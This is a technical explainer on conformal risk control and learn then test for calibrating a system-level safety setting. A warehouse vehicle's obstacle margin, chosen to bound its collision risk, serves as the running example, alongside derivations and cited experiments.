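# Calibrating system-level loss with conformal risk control and learn then test

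## How does calibrating a whole system differ from calibrating its modules?

Conformal risk control and learn then test are statistical procedures for choosing an adjustable setting of a machine-learning system, such as a decision threshold or a safety margin, so that a chosen measure of harm stays below a stated level. They need a set of past cases and a way to score how badly each one went, but no model of how the data arise or how the system works internally. Both are related to conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s to put valid error bounds on the output of any predictive model.

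These procedures matter for safety because most learned systems are chains of modules. A mobile robot, for example, has one module that detects obstacles, another that predicts how they will move, and a third that plans a path. Engineers usually test these modules one at a time, but people care about how the whole robot behaves, especially whether it hits anyone. A guarantee on one module implies little about the robot's behavior without an argument connecting the two.

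### Split conformal prediction

The standard guarantee for a single module comes from split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002. An engineer trains a model and keeps back a calibration set: n examples with known answers that played no part in the training. A score s(x, y) measures how badly the answer y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For a numerical prediction, the usual score is the absolute error. The engineer computes the scores S₁, …, Sₙ on the calibration set, picks a tolerable error rate α, and takes as threshold q̂ the k-th smallest score, where

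k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean "round up". With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the method outputs a prediction set containing every answer whose score is at most q̂.

The claim is that coverage, the probability that this set contains the true answer, is at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the calibration examples and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but exchangeable values need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of two coin-like values that disagree three times out of four. Knowing one value helps predict the other, but swapping them does not change their joint distribution.

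Now let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case's true answer. Under exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to land at any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list of all the scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. (Ties can only raise that probability.) Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores exactly when it is at most q̂, the k-th smallest of the other n. The set therefore covers the true answer with probability at least 1 − α.

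The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model gets large prediction sets. If n is so small that k exceeds n, there is no k-th score, so q̂ is infinite by convention and the set contains every possible answer. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that avoiding this requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 9 examples for a 10% error rate and 999 for 0.1%. It also explains that the probability averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the new case, so for a robot it describes the average over many runs rather than any particular run.

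### A warehouse vehicle

For example, a driverless vehicle might carry pallets through a warehouse where people are walking. Its detector draws a box around every person and object in view, its motion predictor estimates where each box will be over the next few seconds, and its planner chooses a path and a speed. A single setting λ, in metres, enlarges every detected box before the other two modules receive it, so a larger λ is meant to be more cautious. Each trip is one episode, with a loss of 1 if the vehicle hits someone and 0 otherwise.

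One way to choose λ is split conformal prediction. The score of a calibration image is the smallest enlargement that would have made the box cover the real obstacle, and the threshold q̂ becomes λ. If α = 0.05 gives λ = 0.3 m, the operator can claim that a box enlarged by 0.3 m covers its obstacle with at least 95% probability, but that figure alone isn't enough to work out how often the vehicle hits people.

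Many detection errors are harmless. If the vehicle is driving away from a shelf and misses a person standing behind the shelf, nobody is in danger. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception components in automated driving, separates hazardous misperceptions from benign ones. Failing to detect a car, for example, can be hazardous when the car is close and benign when it is far away. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, which a false alarm in a neighbouring lane may not do. Prediction errors can also be harmless. In a simulated collision-avoidance test, *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) includes obstacle paths with occasional excursions that cause large prediction errors without necessarily causing much risk.

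The system can also fail when the detector stays within its tolerance, which is more worrying. Suppose a person steps out from between two racks and the detector places the box 0.2 m off, within the 0.3 m tolerance. The predictor treats the person as stationary. The planner revises its path every half second, so at 2 m/s the vehicle travels a metre between revisions. It hits the person, even though the detector stayed within tolerance for the whole trip.

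Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, found states like this in a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance system. In these states, so little time remained that a collision would follow whether or not the camera detected the other aircraft. They also showed why the size of an error is a poor guide to its danger. In their example, a controller must keep a pendulum upright using camera images. When the pendulum leans at an angle of 0.2, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push it back, while an estimate of 0.0 makes the controller do nothing. Both errors are 0.2, so any tolerance on the absolute error treats them alike. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in driving, where overestimating the distance to a truck is more dangerous than underestimating it. When Corso and colleagues trained the aircraft detector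 to account for these downstream consequences, near mid-air collisions in simulation fell by 37% compared with an ordinarily trained detector.

The detector's guarantee also applies per image, and a trip contains thousands of images, so a detector with a 5% miss rate per image can still miss something on every trip. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, tested a setup close to the warehouse example, in which a four-legged robot walked among chairs with a calibrated margin around every detected box. They calibrated the margin to an 85% target in two ways. Averaging the detector's errors over rooms and over viewpoints within each room gave a margin of 0.02 m. With that margin, the robot missed an obstacle in all 30 hardware trials and collided in half of them. They then treated a whole room as one case and required a margin that worked from every sampled viewpoint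 in it. The margin rose to 0.73 m, and the robot was safe in 90% of trials.

Most of the difference there came from changing what counted as a case. With the small margin, obstacles were missed every time but collisions occurred half the time, so error and hazard differed within the same set of trials. *CoSMO* (2026), a mapping method for robots that meet unfamiliar objects, also separates the two. It guarantees how often its sets of obstacle labels contain the right one, but not how often collisions occur. In experiments, its rate on the collision measure was 9.8%, compared with 25.5% for a geometry-only baseline.

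### Two routes to a system-level bound

The modular approach derives a guarantee for the whole system from guarantees on its modules. It calibrates each module so that its error exceeds a set tolerance with probability at most α₁ for the detector, α₂ for the predictor and α₃ for the planner. A hazard is a state or event of the whole system that can lead to harm. If we assume that no hazard arises when every module stays within its tolerance, the probability of a hazard is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃.

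Adding the error rates of the individual steps gives a valid upper bound on the chance that any step fails. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, states this for any chain of decisions, whatever method certified each step and however the failures depend on one another. It is easy to forget to add the error rates. Kotte (2026) notes in *PASC* that if three stages each have 90% coverage and fail independently, all three succeed only 72.9% of the time. On a real pipeline that finds names in text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns them types, Kotte measured 86.5% coverage where a user might have expected 90%. Dividing the 10% error allowance among the three stages raised coverage to 93.4%.

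That overshoot is typical, because an input that is hard for one module is often hard for the next, and a sum of error rates counts the shared failures more than once. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, found both undercoverage and overcoverage in a system that estimates depth from photographs of rooms and then predicts how much two views overlap. With a 90% target, intervals calibrated on the overlap module alone contained the true overlap at most 27.5% of the time, because they did not account for errors in the depth map. Adding a bound on the depth module's contribution raised coverage to 99.6%, but the intervals were about a third wider than end-to-end calibration needed. In robot navigation, *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which loose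 bounds on collision probability made planners overcautious, so that they collided far less often than the bounds allowed.

An overcautious bound is still valid. The assumption that no hazard occurs when every module is within tolerance is less secure, and someone has to prove it for each system. In simple tasks the proof is short. Lindemann and colleagues describe a robot that must come within 0.6 units of a place it knows only through a noisy sensor. They calibrate a bound C on the sensor's error and make the planner come within 0.6 − C of the sensor's reading. The error and the goal are both distances, so whenever the error is below C, the triangle inequality guarantees that the robot comes within 0.6 units of the true place.

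Harder tasks need more complex methods. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the perception error, computes every state the system could reach under that error, and checks that none is unsafe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which are specifications for a perception module that, if met, keep the whole system inside a safe region. Dixit and colleagues extend a guarantee about bounding boxes to one about collisions by requiring a "safe planner", one that never hits an obstacle the map contains. They also assume that the robot knows its own state and that the obstacles stand still. The last assumption holds for chairs, but people in the warehouse walk, hesitate and react to the vehicle, so the guarantee would have to be derived again for that setting.

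The direct approach drops the assumption and scores the trip itself. For each calibration trip i, the operator records a loss Lᵢ(λ) with the setting at λ. A loss can be any bounded number that scores how badly a case went, and B is its largest possible value. Here the loss is 1 if someone is hit and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss over the population of trips, which here is the probability that someone is hit on a trip. The operator chooses a risk level α, such as one trip in a thousand, and looks for a λ that keeps the risk at or below α, preferably without more caution than necessary. The most cautious setting is a fallback with zero loss, in which the vehicle declines the trip and stays parked. The operator uses this fallback if no other setting qualifies.

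Conformal risk control picks λ so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. Learn then test tests each candidate setting as a statistical hypothesis and keeps those that pass. Either could calibrate the vehicle, and people already calibrate robots this way. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) defines the loss as the fraction of missions on which a robot's decision rule picks an infeasible route, and uses 100 robots to set a decision margin.

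The operator could use the same mathematics to tune the same λ on either route. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that its method reduces to split conformal prediction if the loss is 1 whenever a prediction set misses the true answer. The routes differ in what they score and what counts as a case. On the direct route, the missed person behind the vehicle adds nothing to the loss, the late replanning adds a collision to it, and nobody has to work out in advance which module errors matter.

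However, a single number for the whole trip does not show which module to repair, and *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) criticizes treating pipelines as black boxes for this reason. Joint calibration may also be impossible. Li gives the case of modules from different vendors, or with different release cycles, whose owners share only a certificate or a pass/fail log. Recorded footage is also not enough to compute Lᵢ(λ), because a larger λ sends the vehicle along a different path, where it sees different things and people respond to it differently. Dixit and colleagues call this problem, as it affects the detector, closed-loop distribution shift. Computing the loss therefore requires driving or simulating the trips at the settings under test.

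Whether the direct route is worth that trouble depends first on whether it closes the gap between claims about components and claims about the system, given that the bound covers only the harm that the loss records, on trips exchangeable with the calibration trips. It also depends on how much data the route needs. Each trip yields thousands of labelled images for the detector's engineers but only one case for the direct route, and if the vehicle is good, the loss will be zero in almost every case.

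## How does conformal risk control bound the expected loss?

Conformal risk control (CRC) starts from a table of losses. For each of the n calibration cases, the operator needs the loss Lᵢ(λ) at every setting under consideration. The operator then chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and uses the fallback if no setting satisfies the inequality. Call the chosen setting λ̂. The guarantee is that the expected loss of the next case at λ̂ is at most α.

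The left-hand side is an average over n + 1 cases, the n calibration cases and the next one. The next case's loss is still unknown, so the rule uses its largest possible value, B. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, describe the same inequality as a budget of (n + 1)α, which the sum of the calibration losses and B cannot exceed.

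Suppose the warehouse operator has run 999 trips at each candidate margin, with a loss of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and wants α = 0.01. Including the next trip, the total loss can be at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The next trip's outcome is unknown, so the calculation assumes a loss of 1 for it, which leaves at most 9 for the observed trips. The operator therefore picks the smallest margin at which at most 9 of the 999 trips end in a collision. The probability that the next trip ends in a collision is then at most 1%.

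The operator doesn't have to test every margin. If more caution never adds a collision, the total never rises as λ grows, so the operator can use a binary search, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in *Conformal Risk Control*. With 64 candidate margins, the search takes about seven tests, each covering all 999 trips.

### The conditions

The guarantee needs five things to be true of the losses:

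- **Exchangeability.** Each trip has its own loss curve, which gives the loss at every margin, and the n + 1 curves must be exchangeable.
- **A ceiling.** No loss exceeds B at any setting. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, warn that the largest loss in the calibration set can't serve as B, because the next case may be worse. For a collision indicator, B is plainly 1. If the loss were the repair bill, the operator would need a real cap on it.
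- **Monotonicity.** The loss never rises as λ grows, so a larger margin never turns a safe trip into a collision. The vehicle calculation takes this for granted. Real vehicles can violate it, and the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B.
- **Right-continuity.** At a setting where the loss drops, it already has its lower value. This is a technical condition, which ensures that there is a smallest qualifying setting.
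- **A safe end point.** At the most cautious setting, every case has a loss of at most α. A parked vehicle has zero loss, so the fallback meets this condition.

Since the conditions concern only the losses, λ could belong to the detector or the planner, or it could change both at once.

The method needs a ceiling on the loss, but some harms have no natural maximum. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest transforming an unbounded loss into a bounded one, for instance by taking its inverse tangent. The rule can then be used, but it bounds the average of the transformed loss. A few enormous losses barely change that average, so bounding it does not limit the average of the original loss.

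### Why the bound holds

The proof compares λ̂ with λ′, the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses, including the next case's, is at most α. Finding λ′ would require knowing the next case's loss curve in advance. Such a setting exists because every loss is at most α at the most cautious end, and right-continuity ensures that the average is at most α at λ′ itself. For the vehicle, λ′ is the smallest margin at which at most 10 of the 1,000 trips end in a collision.

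The operator's choice, λ̂, is always at least as cautious as λ′. The operator's test uses B as the loss for the next case, and the true loss is at most B. If a setting passes this test, its true average loss over all n + 1 cases is therefore also at most α, so it passes the better-informed test too. This means the smallest setting that passes the better-informed test can't be larger than the smallest that passes the operator's test, so λ′ ≤ λ̂. If no setting passes the operator's test, λ̂ is the most cautious setting, and again λ′ ≤ λ̂.

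The setting λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 loss curves, because reordering them leaves their average unchanged. By exchangeability, if we know the n + 1 curves but not their order, the next case's curve is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses there, which is at most α by the definition of λ′. In the warehouse, at most 10 of the 1,000 trips end in a collision at λ′, and the next trip is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it ends in a collision with probability at most 10/1,000. This argument doesn't apply directly to λ̂, because the operator computed λ̂ from the first n cases alone, and swapping the next case with one of them could change λ̂.

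Because the loss is monotone and λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′, the next case's loss at λ̂ is no larger than its loss at λ′, whatever that case is. The expected loss at λ′ is at most α, so the expected loss at λ̂ is too.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, splits this reasoning into two results. First, monotone losses make the choice of λ stable, meaning that leaving a case out of the data when choosing λ doesn't increase the average loss on the cases left out. Second, any stable procedure controls the risk, with a looser bound if it is less stable. Only the first result uses monotonicity, so a method for non-monotone losses has to establish stability another way.

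As with split conformal prediction, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the true collision rate at the λ̂ an operator obtains may be somewhat above 1%. Learn then test limits the chance of this.

### Split conformal prediction as a special case

Conformal risk control (CRC) reduces to split conformal prediction when the loss is 1 if the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. The sum of the losses is then the number of calibration scores above λ, and the CRC inequality requires that number to be at most α(n + 1) − 1. Equivalently, at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n scores must be at or below λ. The smallest such λ is the split conformal threshold q̂.

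The same translation works for any monotone loss that is either 0 or 1. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) writes the miscoverage loss as 1 when λ is below a critical value Tᵢ and 0 otherwise. For a warehouse trip, Tᵢ is the smallest margin that would have avoided a collision. To allow at most 9 collisions in 999 trips, the operator sets λ̂ to the tenth largest of these margins, which is the 990th smallest. The arithmetic is the same as on the modular route, except that the operator sorts one margin per trip instead of one per image.

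Critical margins also show why the operator can't simply require the observed collision rate to be at most α. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this simpler rule fails because the observed average fluctuates in a finite sample. Suppose there are 100 trips, all with different critical margins, and α is 1%. The simpler rule would allow one collision, so λ would equal the second largest critical margin. The next trip would then end in a collision if its critical margin were among the two largest of the 101, which has probability 2/101, almost twice the intended rate. CRC allows no collisions in this case, so the probability is 1/101, just under 1%.

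### How far below α the risk falls

A rule that always parked the vehicle would satisfy the same upper bound, so it matters how much caution CRC adds beyond what is needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least

α − 2B/(n + 1)

under some extra conditions. The losses must be independent draws from one distribution and never negative, and there must be no particular setting at which a loss has a positive probability of jumping. The last condition means that, with probability 1, no two cases have a jump at the same λ.

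The gap of 2B/(n + 1) has two sources. First, the rule assigns the unseen case a loss of B, though its actual loss may be zero. Second, the average moves in steps. When λ increases past the point where one case's loss drops, the total can fall by as much as B, so the average can go from just over the limit to B/(n + 1) below it. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that come arbitrarily close to the full gap, so no smaller constant works in general. For losses that are only 0 or 1, the bound on the gap can be halved.

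With 999 trips, the general formula puts the vehicle's expected collision rate between 0.8% and 1%. Aldirawi and Guo give an exact value for losses that drop once from B to zero, each at a different point inside the range of settings:

(B/(n + 1)) × ⌊(n + 1)α/B⌋

where the brackets mean "round down". For 999 trips and α = 0.01 this is exactly 1%, so none of the allowance goes to waste. With 998 trips, the budget is 9.99, the operator can tolerate only 8 collisions, and the expected rate falls to 9/999, or about 0.9%.

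Strictly, the conditions of that formula require that the vehicle would hit someone on every trip if it had no margin. The ranking argument requires much less, because only the largest critical margins affect the choice of margin. The 1% figure still holds if at least 10 of the 1,000 trips would end in a collision at the least cautious setting and those trips' critical margins all differ.

The lower bound can't avoid some requirement of this kind. Aldirawi and Guo explicitly require that, at the least cautious setting, the average loss over all n + 1 cases be at least α − B/(n + 1). If the vehicle would hit someone on only 3 trips in 1,000 with no margin, the rule nearly always selects no margin, and the expected rate is about 0.3%. This is well below the supposed minimum of 0.8% only because the vehicle was already safer than required.

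A coarse grid of settings is a more practical source of excess caution. If the operator tests margins only in steps of 10 cm, a single step may prevent collisions on many trips at once. Aldirawi and Guo show that if up to M losses can drop together, the lower bound weakens to α − (M + 1)B/(n + 1). With M = 10 and 999 trips, that bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. The upper bound still holds, so the coarse grid reduces performance without compromising safety.

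Bai and Ramdas show that CRC can also leave part of its budget unused when losses take intermediate values, and that this part can be recovered. For each possible next case, their method adds it to the calibration set and treats each of the n + 1 cases in turn as the unseen one. It then totals the losses and distributes the rest of the (n + 1)α budget. The new setting is never more conservative than CRC's, and the same guarantee holds. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a 15% risk level, the mean risk rose from 14.21% to 14.95% and the average prediction set shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

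The method requires the loss curve of every case that could come next. These curves are easy to list for 100 image labels but much harder to list for warehouse trips. The method would also gain nothing in the 999-trip example, where the rule already uses the whole budget. Bai and Ramdas describe a simpler refinement that may be easier to use on a whole system, which replaces B with an upper bound that depends on λ. If the loss were impact speed and a larger λ also slowed the vehicle, the worst possible loss would be smaller at larger λ, and the operator could use that smaller value for the unseen trip.

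### The original experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on four tasks in computer vision and language. In one, a neural network gave each pixel of a medical image a probability of belonging to a gut polyp, and the output included every pixel with a probability of at least 1 − λ. The loss was the fraction of the polyp's true pixels that the output missed. The researchers pooled images from five public datasets, calibrated on 1,000 of them with α = 0.1, and measured the risk on the remaining 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114.

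Another task used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. The output was a list of objects, and the loss was the fraction of the objects in the photograph that the list left out. With 4,000 calibration images, 1,000 test images and the same α, the mean risk over 1,000 splits was 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052.

Both means fall within the narrow range the theory predicts, between the 0.1 target and a lower bound of 0.0980 for the polyp task and 0.0995 for MS COCO. In the polyp task, the mean is only about a tenth of a standard deviation below 0.1, so many individual splits must have had a measured risk above the target. The variation between splits comes partly from testing on only 781 images and partly from the calibration itself.

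These experiments test single modules. If a module misses a tenth of a polyp's pixels, the effect on the patient depends on what the doctor does next. The loss was also guaranteed to be monotone, because raising λ can only add pixels or objects to the output, which can't increase the fraction missed. There is no such guarantee for a vehicle's margin. The mathematics still extends to decisions. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which concerns building controllers from requirements written in ordinary language, states essentially the same conditions for a family of decision rules ordered by how conservative they are.

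Averages can also hide differences between kinds of case. Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, observe that CRC often overprotects easy inputs and underprotects hard ones. A vehicle could meet its 1% target with a 0.5% collision rate on the 90% of trips that use quiet aisles and a 5.5% rate on the 10% that cross a busy loading area. They estimate how risk varies with the input and calibrate a common risk target instead of a common threshold. The average guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor, but equal protection depends on good estimates. Aldirawi and Guo instead run the rule separately within each group, which gives every group its own guarantee but leaves each with fewer calibration cases.

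### Several losses at once

An operator may want to limit more than one kind of harm. Suppose the vehicle may hit a person on at most 0.2% of trips and scrape a rack on at most 1%. With 999 trips, the first limit allows one collision with a person and the second allows nine scrapes. The operator applies the rule to each loss separately and uses the larger of the two margins. If the limit for people requires 0.55 m and the limit for racks requires 0.4 m, the vehicle uses 0.55 m.

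Each separately chosen λ controls its own loss, and moving to a larger λ can't increase any of the losses, so every bound still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this works for any number of losses, even infinitely many, and the operator doesn't have to tighten the individual limits as losses are added. Each bound covers only one loss, so to limit the chance that a trip has either kind of accident, the operator should define a single loss that is 1 if either occurs and calibrate on that.

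A bound on average damage allows a few very damaging trips if the others cause little damage. Redefining the loss can also address this problem. To limit how often damage exceeds some amount, the operator can score a trip as 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, which keeps the loss monotone. The operator could instead bound the conditional value at risk, the average loss among the worst few per cent of cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether a CRC-style guarantee was possible for this measure, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) provides one, still for monotone and exchangeable losses.

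A single λ can be too coarse for controlling several harms, since the vehicle keeps the 0.55 m margin around racks as well as people. *MultiRisk* (2025) deals with several constraints and describes an earlier method, Sequential Conformal Risk Control, that has three settings. The first setting affects all three losses, and each of the other two affects only one, so the operator can tighten one limit without tightening them all. Each loss must still not rise as any of its settings becomes more cautious. This rules out late deliveries as one of the losses, because they become more common as the margin grows and peak when the vehicle stays parked.

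## How does learn then test certify a setting?

Conformal risk control (CRC) limits the risk only on average over calibration sets, so the set an operator collects may give a margin that is too small. With 999 trips and α = 0.01, if critical margins vary continuously, the true collision rate at CRC's setting follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution over calibration sets. The rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets, 1.57% for about 5%, and 2% for about 0.5%. For a less demanding risk level of α = 0.1 and 500 cases, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* still puts the chance that the risk exceeds α at 48%.

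Learn then test (LTT) limits the chance of such a bad draw. With probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration set, every setting it certifies has a true risk of at most α. The operator fixes α and δ in advance. The examples below use δ = 0.05 unless otherwise stated.

### From confidence bounds to hypothesis tests

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) introduced an earlier method that gives the same kind of guarantee for monotone losses. For each λ, the operator computes an upper confidence bound, a number that lies below the true risk with probability at most δ. The operator then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is under α at that setting and at every more cautious one. A monotone risk crosses α at a single boundary, and the operator can pick a λ on the wrong side only if the bound fails at that boundary. It's therefore enough for the bound to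 be reliable at one setting at a time. This argument doesn't work without monotonicity, because the risk could cross α in many places.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, removed the need for monotonicity by treating each setting as a separate hypothesis. The procedure has five steps:

1. List a finite grid of candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
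2. For each setting λ, state the null hypothesis that R(λ) > α, meaning that the setting is too risky.
3. Compute a p-value for each null hypothesis from the calibration losses. If the setting really is too risky, its p-value is at most u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1.
4. Reject null hypotheses by a rule that keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below δ. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate. Rejecting a null hypothesis certifies the setting.
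5. Deploy any certified setting, or use the fallback if there are none.

In the last step, the operator can choose any setting on the certified list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the list contains no bad settings, so every method of choosing from it avoids them. The operator can even reuse the same trips to find which certified margin gives the fastest deliveries.

LTT's standard p-values assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from one population, whereas CRC needs only exchangeability. LTT is less restrictive in other ways. The loss need not be monotone, and λ can be a list of several settings. The p-values can also depend on one another in any way, so the operator doesn't need the loss of every trip at every margin. If the vehicle takes a different path at each margin, it can drive a separate batch of trips for each one.

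The procedure also treats the system as a black box. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) applies it to wireless networks whose controllers run AI applications from several outside vendors. The operator can't retrain these applications, but can change the settings they expose and measure the effect on the network, such as how often delays exceed a millisecond.

### Computing a p-value

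Suppose the warehouse operator has chosen a margin of 0.5 m in advance and drives 999 trips with it, with α = 0.01. Each trip's loss is 0 or 1, so the number of collisions follows a binomial distribution. The p-value for k collisions is the probability that a vehicle with a collision rate of exactly 1% would have k or fewer:

p = P(Bin(999, 0.01) ≤ k)

The p-value is 0.029 for 4 collisions and 0.067 for 5, so the operator can certify the margin at δ = 0.05 if there were at most 4 collisions. CRC accepts up to 9 with the same data and α.

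When losses can take values between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a load that the vehicle damages, the count is no longer binomial. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is valid for any loss in this range. Writing R̂ for the average calibration loss, it is the smaller of two quantities:

exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α))  and  e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉)

where e ≈ 2.718 and h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The function h measures how far the observed average is below the limit. In the vehicle example, the second quantity is the exact binomial p-value multiplied by e. With 3 collisions the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 0.028, and with 4 it is 0.078, so the operator could accept only 3. For losses that are only 0 or 1 there's no reason to pay this price, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial test for them.

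The choice of p-value matters most when α is small. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents a simple p-value, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when R̂ is below α, but recommends sharper ones. For 999 trips without a collision, the simple formula gives 0.82, so it could not certify the vehicle. The formula allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, but outcomes vary very little for a vehicle that rarely collides.

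A valid p-value limits the chance of certifying a bad setting, but a good setting can still fail the test. With the exact test, a vehicle whose true collision rate is 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only about 44% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.2% would pass about 95% of the time. For unbounded losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a p-value based on the normal approximation, but it is only guaranteed to be valid as n approaches infinity.

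### Correcting for many settings

The operator will usually want to compare many margins, and every extra test adds another chance of a false certification. In an example from Farzaneh and Simeone, 50 independent tests each have a 1% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is about 39.5%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing δ by the number of settings. The chance that any of them passes wrongly is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is δ. With 64 candidate margins, each p-value must be at most 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. A margin then passes the exact test with at most 1 collision in 999 trips, and passes the Hoeffding–Bentkus test only with none.

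*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) shows how much the bound loosens on a larger grid. The method filters false statements out of a model's descriptions of images, and its loss is the fraction of the remaining statements that are false. This loss isn't monotone, because removing a true statement raises the fraction. With 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 thresholds, a bound that would hold at α = 0.1 for a single threshold holds for all of them together only at 0.170. The paper calls the method conformal risk control, but its guarantee is the high-probability kind that LTT gives.

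Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The operator orders the settings before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. For the vehicle, the natural order is from the largest margin to the smallest. The operator certifies each margin with at most 4 collisions in 999 trips and stops at the first with 5 or more.

Running 64 tests at 5% each gives an overall error probability of at most 5% because the operator must stop at the first failure. A margin is bad if its true risk exceeds α. The operator can certify a bad margin only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. This argument doesn't use monotonicity, so the order affects how many margins the operator certifies but not whether the guarantee holds. If a bad margin comes early, testing will probably stop there and miss any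 good ones further on.

When it isn't clear where the good settings are, the operator can start from several points in the order and divide δ among them. If δ is 0.05 and is split equally among five starts, each chain of tests runs at a level of 0.01, however many settings it contains.

Graphical testing generalizes this idea by letting unused error probability move between settings. The operator gives each setting a share of δ and draws arrows that show where the share goes if the setting passes. For example, suppose the warehouse vehicle can run at two speeds, and the operator tests a sequence of margins at each speed. Both sequences start at a level of 0.025, at which the exact test allows 3 collisions in 999 trips. If every margin at the slower speed passes, that sequence's 0.025 moves to the faster speed, where the remaining tests run at 0.05 and allow 4 collisions. The total chance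 of a false certification stays at or below 0.05.

Statisticians developed graphical testing for clinical trials with a handful of outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a grid of about a million pairs of settings for an image classifier. One setting determined when the classifier declined to answer because an image looked unfamiliar, and the other determined how many labels it gave when it did answer. They limited both the rate of wrongly declined images and the rate of missed labels, with δ = 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the procedure exceeded a limit about 10% of the time, which is the full rate that δ allows. With a grid this large, Bonferroni would have required p-values below about one in ten million.

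Another approach is to find an upper bound that holds for all settings at once. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) develops such bounds for monotone losses. With them, the operator can look at the whole curve of bounds against margins before choosing a margin and a risk level, whereas LTT requires choosing α in advance. The usual objection to such bounds is that they are loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived one for losses that need not be monotone and found it very conservative in their application until the calibration set had around 100,000 cases. They suggest that bounding the risk at every setting is a harder problem than the operator needs to solve.

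### Several risks and several settings

LTT can control several risks together, even when lowering one tends to raise another, as with collisions and late deliveries. The operator changes the null hypothesis to "the setting breaks at least one limit", computes a p-value for each limit, and uses the largest.

Suppose the limits are 1% for collisions and 10% for late deliveries, and that 999 trips at some margin include 2 collisions and 90 late deliveries. The two p-values are about 0.003 and 0.16. The combined p-value is the larger one, 0.16, so the operator can't certify the margin. The observed rate of late deliveries, 9%, is within the limit, but a margin whose true rate is above 10% could still produce it by chance. The larger p-value is valid because a bad setting exceeds at least one limit, and the p-value for that limit is at most δ with probability at most δ. The larger of the two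 p-values is no more likely to be at most δ, so the operator doesn't need to divide δ among the risks.

A setting certified for one risk can still exceed the limit on another. Farzaneh and Simeone calibrated a scheduler for a simulated wireless network, limiting the average delay to 10 ms for one class of traffic and 12 ms for a second. When they controlled only the first delay, the second exceeded its limit in 83% of 100 runs, and when they controlled only the second, the first exceeded its limit in 87%. Testing both limits together kept both delays within bounds.

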